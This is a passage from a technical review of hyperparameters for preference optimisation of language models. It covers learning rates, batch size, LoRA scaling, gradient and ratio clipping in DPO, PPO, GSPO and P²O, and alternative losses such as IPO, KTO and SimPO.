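Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in the code repository for *SimPO*, call the learning rate the most critical hyperparameter in preference optimisation. They recommend trying 3 × 10⁻⁷, 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, and warn that a rate as high as 10⁻⁵ can make a model write incoherent sentences or repeat itself completely. Their four published configurations are:

| Starting model | Learning rate | β | Target margin γ |
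|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Llama3-Base | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama3-Instruct | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The learning rate varies by a factor of three across models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, so even this recipe has no single value that suits every model. The repository suggests setting γ to between 0.25 and 0.4 times β, but the ratios in the table run from 0.12 to 0.8 and none falls in that range. Meng and colleagues say that γ matters less than the other settings. Pan and colleagues say that SimPO is less robust than DPO because it has no reference model, so DPO may tolerate somewhat higher learning rates.

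Later researchers have largely kept to the same range. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, found that several methods were highly sensitive to the learning rate. They searched from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ and chose 10⁻⁶ for two of their four models. Pan and colleagues took their search ranges from the SimPO work, and nine of their sixteen best configurations used 10⁻⁶, the highest rate they tried, so the range was probably too low for some of the models. Mahadik searched up to 4 × 10⁻⁶, and some of the best settings on UltraFeedback were again at the upper limit. The warning about 10⁻⁵ is worth heeding, but rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ deserve more testing.

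### Published recipes

DPO is still used in 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open multimodal models, describes a five-stage post-training process in which DPO comes after reinforcement learning. The table below compares recent recipes with older ones.

| Recipe | Peak learning rate | β | Batch size (pairs) | Schedule and length | How the settings were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
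| Original DPO defaults, 2023 (history) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 64 | One or more passes | Little tuning |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Pan and colleagues, 2025 (history) | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 | 128 | 6% warm-up, cosine decay, one pass | Searched |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Pan and colleagues, 2025 (history) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 | 128 | 6% warm-up, cosine decay, one pass | Searched |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, 2025, as retrained for *WildTrace* in 2026 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 | 32 | 10% warm-up, linear decay, one pass | Rate, β, warm-up and passes match the OLMo 3 recipe |
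| LLM-jp-4, 8B and 32B, 2026 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.5 | 256 | 5% warm-up, 20% at the peak, then decay to zero | One configuration for both sizes |
| Wolof-adapted models, up to 14B, 2026 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 | 512 | 5% warm-up, cosine decay | Searched at 0.6B, inherited by larger models |

The values of β are not directly comparable, because the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) specifies summed log-probabilities, whereas OLMo's β of 5 applies to a length-normalised loss. For 500-token responses, LLM-jp-4's β of 0.5 therefore has about 50 times the effect of OLMo's. LLM-jp-4's developers also kept sequences of up to 64,000 tokens. If a chosen response has 10,000 tokens, a rise of 0.0004 nats per token brings the modelled probability that it is preferred to about 90% at β = 0.5, and the pair has little influence on training after that.

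Mahadik notes that recipes such as those for Zephyr, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 report settings that worked for a particular model and dataset, and that other projects generally reuse them. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) copied OLMo 3's learning rate, β, warm-up and single pass over the data, but cut the maximum length to about 2,000 tokens to save time.

*Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) searched for a learning rate, but only on its smallest model, trying four rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and six values of β. Neighbouring rates differed by a factor of ten, so the search did not test 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁶. The paper then used the best setting for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Mahadik's estimates of the best rate fell between 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters, which suggests that a rate tuned at 0.6 billion could be too high for the largest model.

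Apertus 1.5 had a similar problem in pretraining. Small-scale tests favoured doubling the previous peak learning rate, but the higher rate did not transfer to the 8-billion-parameter run. The developers discarded that run, which also had a faulty data mixture, and went back to the previous rate.

### Warm-up, batch size and repeated passes

The peak learning rate is a poor predictor of how far a model's weights will move unless the schedule and the number of updates are also known. The learning rate summed over all updates is a useful rough measure of this movement, and is also relevant to the risk of collapse. With AdamW, the sum limits how far a weight can move if successive updates point the same way. Noisy updates partly cancel, so they move it less.

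Warm-up hardly changes this sum. It helps mainly by limiting the damage from the first steps, which are based on little information. AdamW's first step moves almost every weight by the full learning rate, however small the gradient, in a direction that depends on a single batch. The margin Δ is also zero for every pair at that point, so DPO cannot yet give more weight to the pairs it ranks wrongly.

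The shape of the schedule has a larger effect on the total movement. Linear and cosine decay to zero both give an average rate of about half the peak, with or without a linear warm-up. LLM-jp-4's schedule averages 48% of its peak. Khorasani and colleagues raise the rate over 20 updates and then hold it constant. Their average is 83% of the peak over 52 updates and 91% over 104. Copying a peak rate from a decaying schedule into a constant one can therefore nearly double the total movement.

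Larger batches mean fewer updates. One pass over 6,766 pairs takes 211 updates at a batch size of 32, but only 13 at 512. Dividing each recipe's peak learning rate by its batch size gives a rough estimate of how much each pair changes the model, and this ranks the recipes in the table differently than peak rate does. The Wolof models have the highest peak rate, five times that of OLMo 3, but their rate per pair is less than a third of OLMo 3's. Large batches also average out noise, which makes the direction of their updates more consistent, so the real difference is smaller than this estimate implies. But a developer who quadruples the batch size and keeps everything else fixed should still expect training to change the model less.

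A second pass over the data doubles the number of updates and puts relatively more weight on the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, some of which will be mislabelled. By then, the model ranks most pairs correctly and their weights have fallen. A pair with βΔ = −2.2 has nine times the weight of one with βΔ = 2.2.

Pan and colleagues compared one pass with two, using ordinary DPO. With the second pass, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 10.5% to 11.0% for a model built on Llama-3.2-3B-Base, and fell from 36.3% to 35.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Both changes are too small to mean much without repeated runs. Still, the results suggest that one pass is a sensible default at these rates, and that the low search range did little harm to the performance of these two models.

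### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adapters need higher learning rates than full training. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and replaces it in the calculation with

W + (α/r) · BA

where A and B are small trainable matrices, r is their rank and α is a constant that the developer chooses. B normally starts at zero, so at first the size of the change in W depends on the small random numbers in A. With a common initialisation, 4,096 inputs, r = 16 and α = 32, the first AdamW step moves a typical entry of the combined matrix by about 7% of the learning rate. In full training it moves by about 100%.

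Published rates for adapters are accordingly some 20 to 100 times the usual 10⁻⁶:

- *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports 10⁻⁴, chosen on 500 held-out examples from a range of 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁴. The runs used rank 16, β = 0.1, a batch size of 64, 100 warm-up steps and one pass.
- *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 5 × 10⁻⁵ with an effective batch size of 8, and one pass in most runs.
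- For *SP3O* (2026), researchers plotted toxicity against KL divergence at several rates. DPO's curve stopped improving below 2 × 10⁻⁵, so they used that rate.

The effect of a learning rate depends on the rank and α, so it makes sense to copy all three from a recipe together. The safety-training runs used ranks of 16 and 64 with the same α of 32. By the calculation above, quadrupling the rank at a fixed α halves the typical first change in W. Keeping a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ when moving from adapters to full training would be a far more serious mistake, since that is five times the rate Meng and colleagues warn against.

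### A grid of rates and durations

Khorasani and colleagues varied the learning rate and the length of training together for two modified DPO losses. Both losses require a larger margin m when annotators preferred the chosen response more strongly, and both use a learned scale q for each prompt. The "advantage-only" loss replaces βΔ with βΔ/q − m, and the "whole-residual" loss replaces it with (βΔ − m)/q.

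The runs trained all the weights of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2, with β = 0.05 and a batch size of 128. One pass over the data took 52 updates, and two took 104. The table shows each model's win rate on 224 prompts against a single DPO model trained for 104 updates, as judged by a reward model.

| Learning rate | Advantage-only, 52 updates | Advantage-only, 104 updates | Whole-residual, 52 updates | Whole-residual, 104 updates |
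|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 54.7% | 56.0% | 56.0% | 60.3% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 56.9% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 53.1% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 55.4% | 54.7% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

The summed learning rate varies elevenfold across the runs, yet the advantage-only results stay within about two points of each other. The whole-residual results span ten points but show no clear trend with the summed rate. A second pass helps at the lowest and highest learning rates and hurts at the middle one, which looks more like noise than a real interaction between learning rate and number of passes.

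Each 95% confidence interval extends about six points either way, but the full uncertainty is larger because the intervals reflect only the choice of test prompts and every run used the same training seed. The choice of metric also matters. The whole-residual run with the best win rate had an average reward 0.82 above the DPO model's, while the run with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 52 updates was 1.49 above.

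The grid therefore can't identify a best setting. It does show that raising the learning rate fivefold from 10⁻⁶ caused no obvious breakdown in a small model over a short run, but this may not hold for larger models, longer runs or the standard DPO loss. In earlier tuning on the HelpSteer3 dataset, the researchers selected 10⁻⁶ for SimPO and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for SPO-basic, another loss without a reference model, so the best rate can also depend on the loss.

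### Signs of a poor learning rate

The clearest sign that the learning rate is too high is that the model's answers become repetitive or incoherent. In milder cases, the model scores below the SFT model it started from. This happened with the worst combinations of learning rate and β in Mahadik's grid, where the best and worst settings were 295 Elo points apart. A margin that rises sharply within the first few dozen updates is an earlier warning, because the worked example shows that such a rise takes little change per token. Too small a β can also let the model drift too far, so the simplest check is to repeat the run at a third of the learning rate with β unchanged.

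When the learning rate is too low, the margin stays close to zero and the answers barely differ from the SFT model's. A loss stuck near 0.69 is weaker evidence of a low rate, because a very small β can also cause it. The margin or the KL divergence from the reference model can be used to tell the two causes apart. If evaluation scores are still rising when the schedule ends, either a higher rate or a longer run may help. Trying the higher rate first takes less compute, because it adds no updates.

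## Clipping gradients, probability ratios and margins

In preference training, "clipping" can mean limiting gradients, probability ratios or margins. These are different quantities, so a threshold that suits one can't be used to choose a threshold for another.

| Operation | What it limits | Effect beyond the limit | Where it is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-norm clipping | The length of the gradient for a whole batch | The gradient keeps its direction but becomes shorter | Most training runs, with any loss |
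| Ratio clipping | A probability under the current model divided by the same probability under an earlier version | The token or response usually adds nothing to the gradient | PPO, GRPO and their variants |
| Margin clipping | A log-ratio or margin measured against the reference model | The pair adds nothing to the gradient | A few offline losses |

Standard DPO has no clipping range. Its loss compares the trained model only with the frozen reference model, so it has no ratio to an earlier policy that could be clipped, and it does not cap the margin. A clipping value in a DPO configuration file is almost certainly a gradient-norm cap, which is an optimiser setting.

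### Capping the gradient norm

Gradient-norm clipping is meant to limit the damage from an unusual batch. It multiplies the gradient g by min(1, c/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length across all parameters and c is the cap. With c = 1, a gradient of norm 4 shrinks to norm 1, and a gradient of norm 0.5 stays as it is. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a pretraining run in which a cap of 1.0 took effect on only 0.16% of steps once training had settled, and never on two steps in a row.

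The same cap can have very different effects in preference training, where gradient sizes vary much more. A DPO run's first gradients are 50 times as large at β = 0.5 as at β = 0.01. *Unified Preference Optimization* (2024) measured the gradient norm of another offline loss, DRO-V. It was about 21 without the loss's regularisation term, 131 with a regularisation strength of 0.5 and 257 with a strength of 1. A cap of 1.0 would shrink nearly all of these gradients.

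If the cap takes effect at every step, its exact value hardly matters under AdamW, which cancels constant factors. Under SGD, every update then has the same length, whatever the value of β. With AdamW, the cap matters mainly when it affects only some batches, because it then reduces the influence of the largest gradients. A fixed cap may not keep doing this throughout a run. *ZClip* (2025) shows a 1-billion-parameter model whose gradient norm kept spiking under a cap of 1.0, because the cap stayed fixed while typical norms changed during training.

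No published study appears to ablate the cap in DPO. The closest evidence comes from online training. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent* (2025) reports PPO runs on a question-answering task with and without the cap. The model collapsed shortly after reaching its best performance when the cap was off, and turning it on delayed the decline but did not prevent it. For DPO, it seems sensible to keep a cap of about 1.0 as protection against unusual batches, log the norm before clipping, and not rely on the cap to stabilise a run whose learning rate is too high.

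### PPO's clipped objective

For one token, PPO maximises

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where r is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer, and A is the advantage. The clip function replaces any r outside the range with the nearest limit. The table works this out for ε = 0.2.

| Ratio r | Objective when A = +1 | Gradient? | Objective when A = −1 | Gradient? |
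|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes | −0.8 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | −0.9 | Yes |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | Yes | −1.1 | Yes |
| 1.3 | 1.2 | No | −1.3 | Yes |

PPO raises a token's probability when its advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. The gradient becomes zero once the probability has changed by more than 20% in the intended direction. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the gradient remains however far it has moved, so later updates can still correct it. On the simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues also tested versions with a KL penalty instead of clipping. These scored between 0.62 and 0.74, all below the best clipped version.

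Clipping removes a token's gradient, but its ratio can still move further out of range because updates for other tokens change the same weights. Clipping also doesn't apply when the advantage is negative and the ratio is high, so the ratio multiplies the gradient with no upper limit. Some implementations add a separate cap for this case, and *DCPO* (2025) lists a maximum ratio of 10.

Ratio clipping also does not replace a gradient-norm cap. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) found that gradient norms in PPO can grow before the ratios leave the clipping range. Tokens with negative advantages caused most of this growth, and the spikes in gradient norm typically came from tokens with probabilities near 0.5.

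### Token ratios and sequence ratios

A clipping range can be interpreted only if we know which ratio it applies to. Suppose an update makes every token in a 200-token answer 0.1% more likely. Each token's ratio is 1.001, well inside a range of 0.8 to 1.2. The ratio for the whole answer is the product of the token ratios, 1.001²⁰⁰, or about 1.22, which is just outside that range. For a 2,000-token answer, it would be about 7.4.

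*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO; Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a third ratio, the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is the whole-answer ratio raised to the power 1/length. In the example this is again 1.001, which puts the answer outside GSPO's published range of 0.9997 to 1.0004. The range has to be this narrow because averaging over hundreds of tokens keeps the ratio very close to 1.

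*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes two mistakes developers can make with clipping in GSPO. If they copy PPO's ±0.2 range into GSPO, the clipped fraction is about 0% and the limit has almost no effect. A 200-token answer would have to become about 7 × 10¹⁵ times as likely before it reached the upper limit. If they instead forget to normalise for length, the clipped fraction is close to 100% and the gradient vanishes. Logging the clipped fraction reveals both mistakes.

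### How online methods changed the range

The original symmetric clipping range treats rare and common tokens very differently. *DAPO* (2025) gives the example of two tokens with positive advantages and probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9. With ε = 0.2, the rare token stops receiving a gradient once its probability passes 0.012, while the common token has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach. The paper also reports that in early runs the model's answers quickly became less varied, until those in some groups were nearly identical and gave GRPO almost nothing to learn from.

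DAPO addresses this by raising the upper ε to 0.28 and leaving the lower one at 0.2. Raising the lower one too would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. On AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, the change raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 36% to 38%. It was one of several changes, added one after another, that together raised the score from 30% to 50%, so the two-point gain depends partly on the order.

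Even with DAPO's wider range, clipping affects low-probability tokens most. In an off-policy test of DAPO, *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) found that clipping removed 35–50% of tokens with probabilities below 0.4 but only 5–15% of those above 0.8. The paper's own method, ACPO, sets a wider range for groups of tokens whose probability ratios vary more. DCPO also adjusts the range, based on each token's probability.

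GSPO clips one probability ratio per answer instead of one per token, and it uses a different clipping range. Zheng and colleagues argue that because the reward is given to a whole answer, the correction for using an older model's answers should also apply to the whole answer. In their comparison, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet the model trained with it improved more for the same compute.

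It is less clear why this works. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-Level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models*, point out that the geometric mean generally differs from the exact importance-sampling weight. When *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the weights from a GSPO-style method but kept the clipping, the learning curves mostly overlapped. This single preliminary experiment suggests that GSPO benefits mainly from dropping some answers rather than from reweighting the rest.

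*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that when clipping applies to whole answers, a local change can still push an entire answer past the limit. A 1,000-token answer crosses GSPO's upper limit of 1.0004 if one token becomes 50% more likely and the rest stay the same.

Soft clipping keeps a limited gradient from tokens outside the clipping range. Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Klear-Reasoner* that hard clipping discards tokens at important decision points and slows learning from bad answers. Their method, GPPO, sets a clipped token's weight to the limit it crossed. With DAPO's range, the weight is 1.28 for a token whose probability has risen too far during training and 0.8 for one whose probability has fallen too far. CISPO also caps the weight but keeps the gradient.

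Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *From log π to π* that a constant weight on the gradient of the log-probability is unstable for tokens that are becoming very unlikely. A weight of 0.8 on that gradient equals a weight of 0.8/π on the gradient of the probability π, which is 8 at π = 0.1 and 800 at π = 0.001. Their method reduces the weight as the probability falls. The growth in 0.8/π is partly due to measuring the gradient with respect to π, since the gradient with respect to the token's own logit never exceeds the weight. But the logit gradient does not shrink as the token becomes less likely, so the log-probability can keep falling, as it can for rejected responses in DPO.

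*ScRPO* (2025) also tested how much the choice of clipping range matters, using maths problems. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tested this too, in a comparison of several losses.

| Method | What the range applies to | Lower and upper ε | Reported effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Each token's ratio | 0.2, 0.28 | The upper value changed the performance level that training approached (*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*) |
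| ScRPO | Each token's ratio | 0.2, 0.27 | An upper value of 0.2 cost 1.1 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.8 at 7 billion |
| DCPO | Each token's ratio, adjusted for its probability | 0.16, 0.2 | – |
| GSPO | Geometric mean over the answer | 0.0003, 0.0004 | This scale worked poorly in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, where 0.004 and 0.005 did about equally well |
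| CISPO | Weight on each token's gradient | Upper value of 4, 5 or 8 | No significant difference |

GSPO and CISPO seem less sensitive than DAPO to the clipping range once it has the right order of magnitude. But a published GSPO range was about ten times too narrow for another team's set-up, so the order of magnitude needs checking.

### Ratio clipping in an offline run

Offline training has no earlier policy that wrote the answers, so ratio clipping requires an artificial one. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) create it in *Proximal Preference Optimization* by saving a snapshot of the model and then updating the model several times on the same batch. Their method, P²O, works as follows:

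1. Draw a batch of preference pairs and save the current model as the snapshot.
2. For each response, compute h, which is β times its log-ratio, and ρ, which is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the snapshot.
3. Compute the weighted margin ρ_c·h_c − ρ_r·h_r, where c is the chosen response and r the rejected one. Compute it again with each ρ clipped to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.
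4. Call the smaller of the two margins m. The loss is −log σ(m), plus λ times the KL divergence from the reference model.
5. Update the model, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the batch has been used K times. An optional rule stops earlier if the ratios stray too far from 1.

The main experiments used ε = 0.15, K = 3 and β = 0.2. The clipping is meant to limit movement within a batch, and the KL penalty to limit total drift.

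A second method, PKTO, borrows from KTO, an offline loss that compares each response with a baseline. The baseline z is the average log-ratio of the chosen responses in the batch. PKTO replaces h_c with h_c − z and uses z − h_r for the rejected response. The published formula subtracts the rejected response's term, which would reward making that response more likely. Liu and colleagues probably intended a plus sign, because they say PKTO reduces to P²O at z = 0, and it does so only with a plus sign.

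### A sign problem in P²O

At the first update on a batch, every ρ is 1 and P²O's margin equals DPO's βΔ. The gradients differ, however, because ρ also depends on the model being trained. Differentiating the chosen response's term with respect to its log-probability gives

βρ_c · (1 + log-ratio of the chosen response)

Where DPO has only β, P²O has an extra factor that turns negative when a response's log-ratio is below −1, that is, when the response is less than about 37% as likely as it was under the reference model. P²O then lowers the probability of a chosen response and raises that of a rejected one.

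If the chosen response has a log-ratio of −3 and the rejected response has one of −8, the model ranks the pair correctly, with a margin of 5. But both responses have become less likely, which is common in DPO. The table shows the two methods' gradients for this pair as multiples of DPO's.

| Response | Log-ratio | DPO | P²O, first update on the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −3 | Up, 1 | Down, 2 |
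| Rejected | −8 | Down, 1 | Up, 7 |

P²O pushes the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses in the wrong direction. This might help with the rejected response, because it stops the log-probability from falling indefinitely, but it makes a modest fall in the chosen response's log-probability self-reinforcing.

Liu and colleagues derive the extra factor in an appendix but do not discuss its sign. They say it is typically close to 1 near convergence, when the model is close to the reference model, and they leave it out of the gradient formula they state. But training is supposed to move the model away from the reference, and their P²O model ended with a KL divergence of 0.87 per token. How often the sign flips depends on whether the code sums or averages log-probabilities over tokens, which the paper leaves unclear. If it sums them, as the formulas do, a fall of 0.01 nats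 per token over 100 tokens reaches the threshold, but if it averages them, the fall must be 1 nat per token, which should be much rarer. Treating ρ as a constant when computing the gradient would remove the problem.

Clipping ρ removes only the gradient that passes through ρ. Because h still depends on the model, a response outside the clipping range keeps an ordinary DPO gradient, multiplied by 0.85 or 1.15. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' statement that a pair outside the range contributes no gradient.

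### What the P²O experiments found

Each run trained on 400 preference pairs and used 100 others to measure how often the model ranked the chosen response higher. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Dataset | DPO | P²O | PKTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 125 million parameters | HH-RLHF | 58% | 62% | 63% |
| | UltraFeedback | 50% | 52% | 51% |
| | Orca | 80% | 85% | 82% |
| GPT-2 Medium, 355 million | HH-RLHF | 57% | 65% | 63% |
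| | UltraFeedback | 43% | 43% | 51% |
| | Orca | 77% | 63% | 80% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | HH-RLHF | 62% | 66% | 65% |
| | UltraFeedback | 42% | 46% | 47% |
| | Orca | 80% | 73% | 80% |

On Orca, P²O came below both DPO and KTO at the two larger sizes, although Liu and colleagues say that their two methods consistently take the top two places. With 100 test pairs, each figure has a 95% margin of error of roughly ten points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. None of the methods learned anything convincing on UltraFeedback, where the best 1-billion-parameter result was worse than random guessing. In a separate stability test with the smallest model on HH-RLHF, P²O scored 54.7% and DPO 56.0%, which reverses their order in the table.

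That test also measured drift as KL per token, which was 1.13 for DPO, 0.87 for P²O and 0.41 for PKTO. But P²O and PKTO include a KL penalty that DPO lacks, and raising P²O's penalty from 0 to 0.1 cut its KL from about 1.0 to 0.3. All methods used a gradient-norm cap of 1.0, so the cap cannot explain the differences.

The remaining experiments varied P²O's settings on the smallest model and HH-RLHF:

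- **Clipping range.** As ε rose from 0.05 to 0.30, the margin and the KL rose steadily. Accuracy peaked at about 0.15 and then fell slightly.
- **Updates per batch.** Accuracy was 51% at K = 1 and 56% at K = 3. At K = 5 the model collapsed, with a KL above 60, although the theory in the paper puts the best K at about 6.7.
- **β.** Accuracy stayed between 54% and 56% from β = 0.05 to 0.5.
- **No clipping.** Accuracy fell to about 48% and the KL rose to about 61.

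The last result shows that P²O needs clipping to control ρ, a multiplier that P²O introduced, but leaves open whether DPO would benefit from clipping. The run without clipping still multiplied h by an unlimited ρ, while plain DPO has no such multiplier and stayed at a KL of 1.13. P²O also adds ε, K and λ to the settings a developer must choose, and training collapses when one of them is set two steps above its recommended value.

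P²O was tested only on models of up to 1 billion parameters, so the results do not show whether it works at the sizes developers normally train. Inputs were also at most 256 tokens long, and if ρ is the probability ratio for the whole response, a fixed ε allows less change per token as responses grow. At ε = 0.15, a 100-token response reaches the upper limit after its log-probability rises by an average of 0.0014 nats per token, and a 1,000-token response reaches it after a tenth of that. The baselines all used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 20 times DPO's usual rate, and made one update per batch, while P²O made three. A convincing test would tune DPO separately, match the number of updates and evaluate newly generated responses as well as rankings.

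### Bounding the margin in χPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, clip the margin. Their method, χPO, scores each response by z + log z instead of DPO's log z, where z is the response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. It then multiplies the difference between the two responses' scores by β and clips the result to between −2R and +2R, where R is the largest possible reward.

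The added z gives large increases in probability much more weight. With β = 0.1 and log-ratios of +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one, the scaled margin is 0.5 in DPO and 1.23 in χPO. If the chosen response's log-ratio rises to +3, the scaled margin grows to 0.6 in DPO and 2.6 in χPO. With R = 1, χPO's margin now exceeds the limit of 2, so the pair stops contributing to training.

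This is meant to stop the model from assigning too much probability to responses that the dataset barely covers. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, χPO's best model can make a response at most about 11 times as likely as the reference model does, up to a constant factor, compared with about 22,000 times under KL regularisation. Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can match any policy whose responses the data covers well, whereas DPO's guarantee requires the data to cover every policy DPO might learn.

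The argument for the clip is that the best model's margins never exceed 2R in absolute value, so a larger margin must be an error. But the gradient also vanishes below −2R, so a pair that the model ranks badly wrong gets no direct correction, whereas DPO gives such a pair nearly its full weight. Losses with a finite target margin limit how large the margin of a correctly ranked pair can grow, but still correct wrong rankings.

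The practical version of χPO also clips the scaled log-ratio to between −88 and 20 before computing the exponential. This second clip is for numerical stability, since e⁸⁸ is close to the largest number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent.

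## Choosing a loss that is easier to tune

Another way to make an offline run easier to tune is to replace the DPO loss, and researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives. Comparisons most often include IPO, KTO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides by response length. Researchers designed two newer losses, ξ-DPO and SimPER, specifically to leave developers fewer settings to choose.

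### Four alternatives to the DPO loss

In the formulas below, R_c and R_r are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, so Δ = R_c − R_r. The responses have lengths of n_c and n_r tokens, and their average log-probabilities per token under the trained model are a_c and a_r.

IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses a squared error:

loss = (Δ − 1/(2τ))²

IPO replaces DPO's coefficient β with τ, so the number of settings stays the same. Unlike DPO, IPO has a finite target margin, which is 5 at τ = 0.1 and 50 at τ = 0.01, and its loss pushes a margin that overshoots the target back towards it. Disagreement between judges lowers the best margin. If 80% of them prefer one answer, the best margin at τ = 0.01 is (0.8 − 0.2) × 50 = 30.

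Some authors write IPO differently. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives it as (βΔ − 1)², which has a target of 1/β, twice as large for the same coefficient. Under SGD, a smaller coefficient slows training in this version but speeds it up in the other. It helps to check which version a library implements before copying a value.

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) scores each response separately, so it also works on data without pairs:

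loss = −λ_c · σ(βR_c − z) − λ_r · σ(z − βR_r)

The baseline z is β times the KL divergence from the reference model, which the software estimates from each batch. The plus sign before the last term of the formula in *SimPO* must be a misprint, because it would reward making rejected responses more likely. KTO also adds the weights λ_c and λ_r, which researchers usually both set to 1 in comparisons.

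KTO has no target margin. It weights a response's gradient by up to β/4 near the baseline, but by less than 0.02β once βR is four units from the baseline in either direction. DPO gives a pair with βΔ = −4 a weight of 0.98β. KTO therefore mostly ignores responses that the model gets badly wrong, which helps if the label is mistaken but slows learning if it is correct.

SimPO compares average log-probabilities directly:

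loss = −log σ(β(a_c − a_r) − γ)

SimPO removes the reference model and adds a target margin γ. The target is soft because the gradient fades only gradually once the scaled gap passes γ. The loss has no penalty for drift, so Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data to limit it, and they found that the KL divergence stayed reasonably small.

LN-DPO keeps the reference model and has the same single coefficient as DPO:

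loss = −log σ(β(R_c/n_c − R_r/n_r))

As in DPO, only the flattening of the sigmoid slows the growth of the margin. Expanding the log-ratios gives SimPO's loss, with γ replaced by β times the difference between the reference model's average per-token log-probabilities for the two responses. Each pair therefore has its own target, which is lower when those log-probabilities are similar.

### How dividing by length changes β

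Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 50. The table shows three possible changes during training.

| Change in log-probability per token | DPO margin | LN-DPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen +0.05, rejected −0.05 | 12.5 | 0.10 |
| Both +0.05 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Both −0.05 | −7.5 | 0 |

In the first row, β = 0.1 gives a scaled margin of 1.25 in DPO, and LN-DPO needs β = 12.5 to match it. For two responses of 200 tokens each, the conversion factor is 200, so SimPO's usual β of 2 to 10 corresponds to 0.01 to 0.05 in DPO, which is within DPO's normal search range. The larger β values in LN-DPO and SimPO therefore don't mean stronger regularisation.

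In the other two rows, the DPO margin changes by 7.5 even though the average log-probability per token changes equally for both responses. If the chosen responses in a dataset are usually longer, a model can lower the DPO loss partly by making long answers more likely.

Whether length normalisation helps DPO depends on the data. In the *SimPO* experiments, it raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% for a model built on the Mistral-7B base model, but lowered it from 26.8% to 21.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Meng and colleagues point out that the first dataset had a strong length bias and the second did not. SimPO depends much more on the normalisation. Removing it cut the same two models' win rates from 21.5% to 11.9% and from 32.1% to 19.1%, and the models wrote long, repetitive text.

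### A test across whole grids

Most papers compare only tuned runs, but a developer with a small budget also needs to know how good a typical run is. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* by training Phi-3 Medium with DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO over full grids of settings. Phi-3 Medium and the reward model that scored its answers are now outdated, but few studies have covered as many settings.

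The runs used a batch size of 256, one or three passes over a safety dataset, and learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. The test prompts came from a different dataset, HH-RLHF. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU-hours, or two weeks on the team's entire cluster of 256 GPUs.

| | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.0 to 3.5 in steps of 0.5 | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 |
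| γ | None | None | 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 |
| Best mean reward | 1.6 | 0.3% higher | 2.7% higher |
| Best win rate against the SFT model | 61% | 62% | 64% |
| KL divergence at the best | 55 | 41 | 44 |

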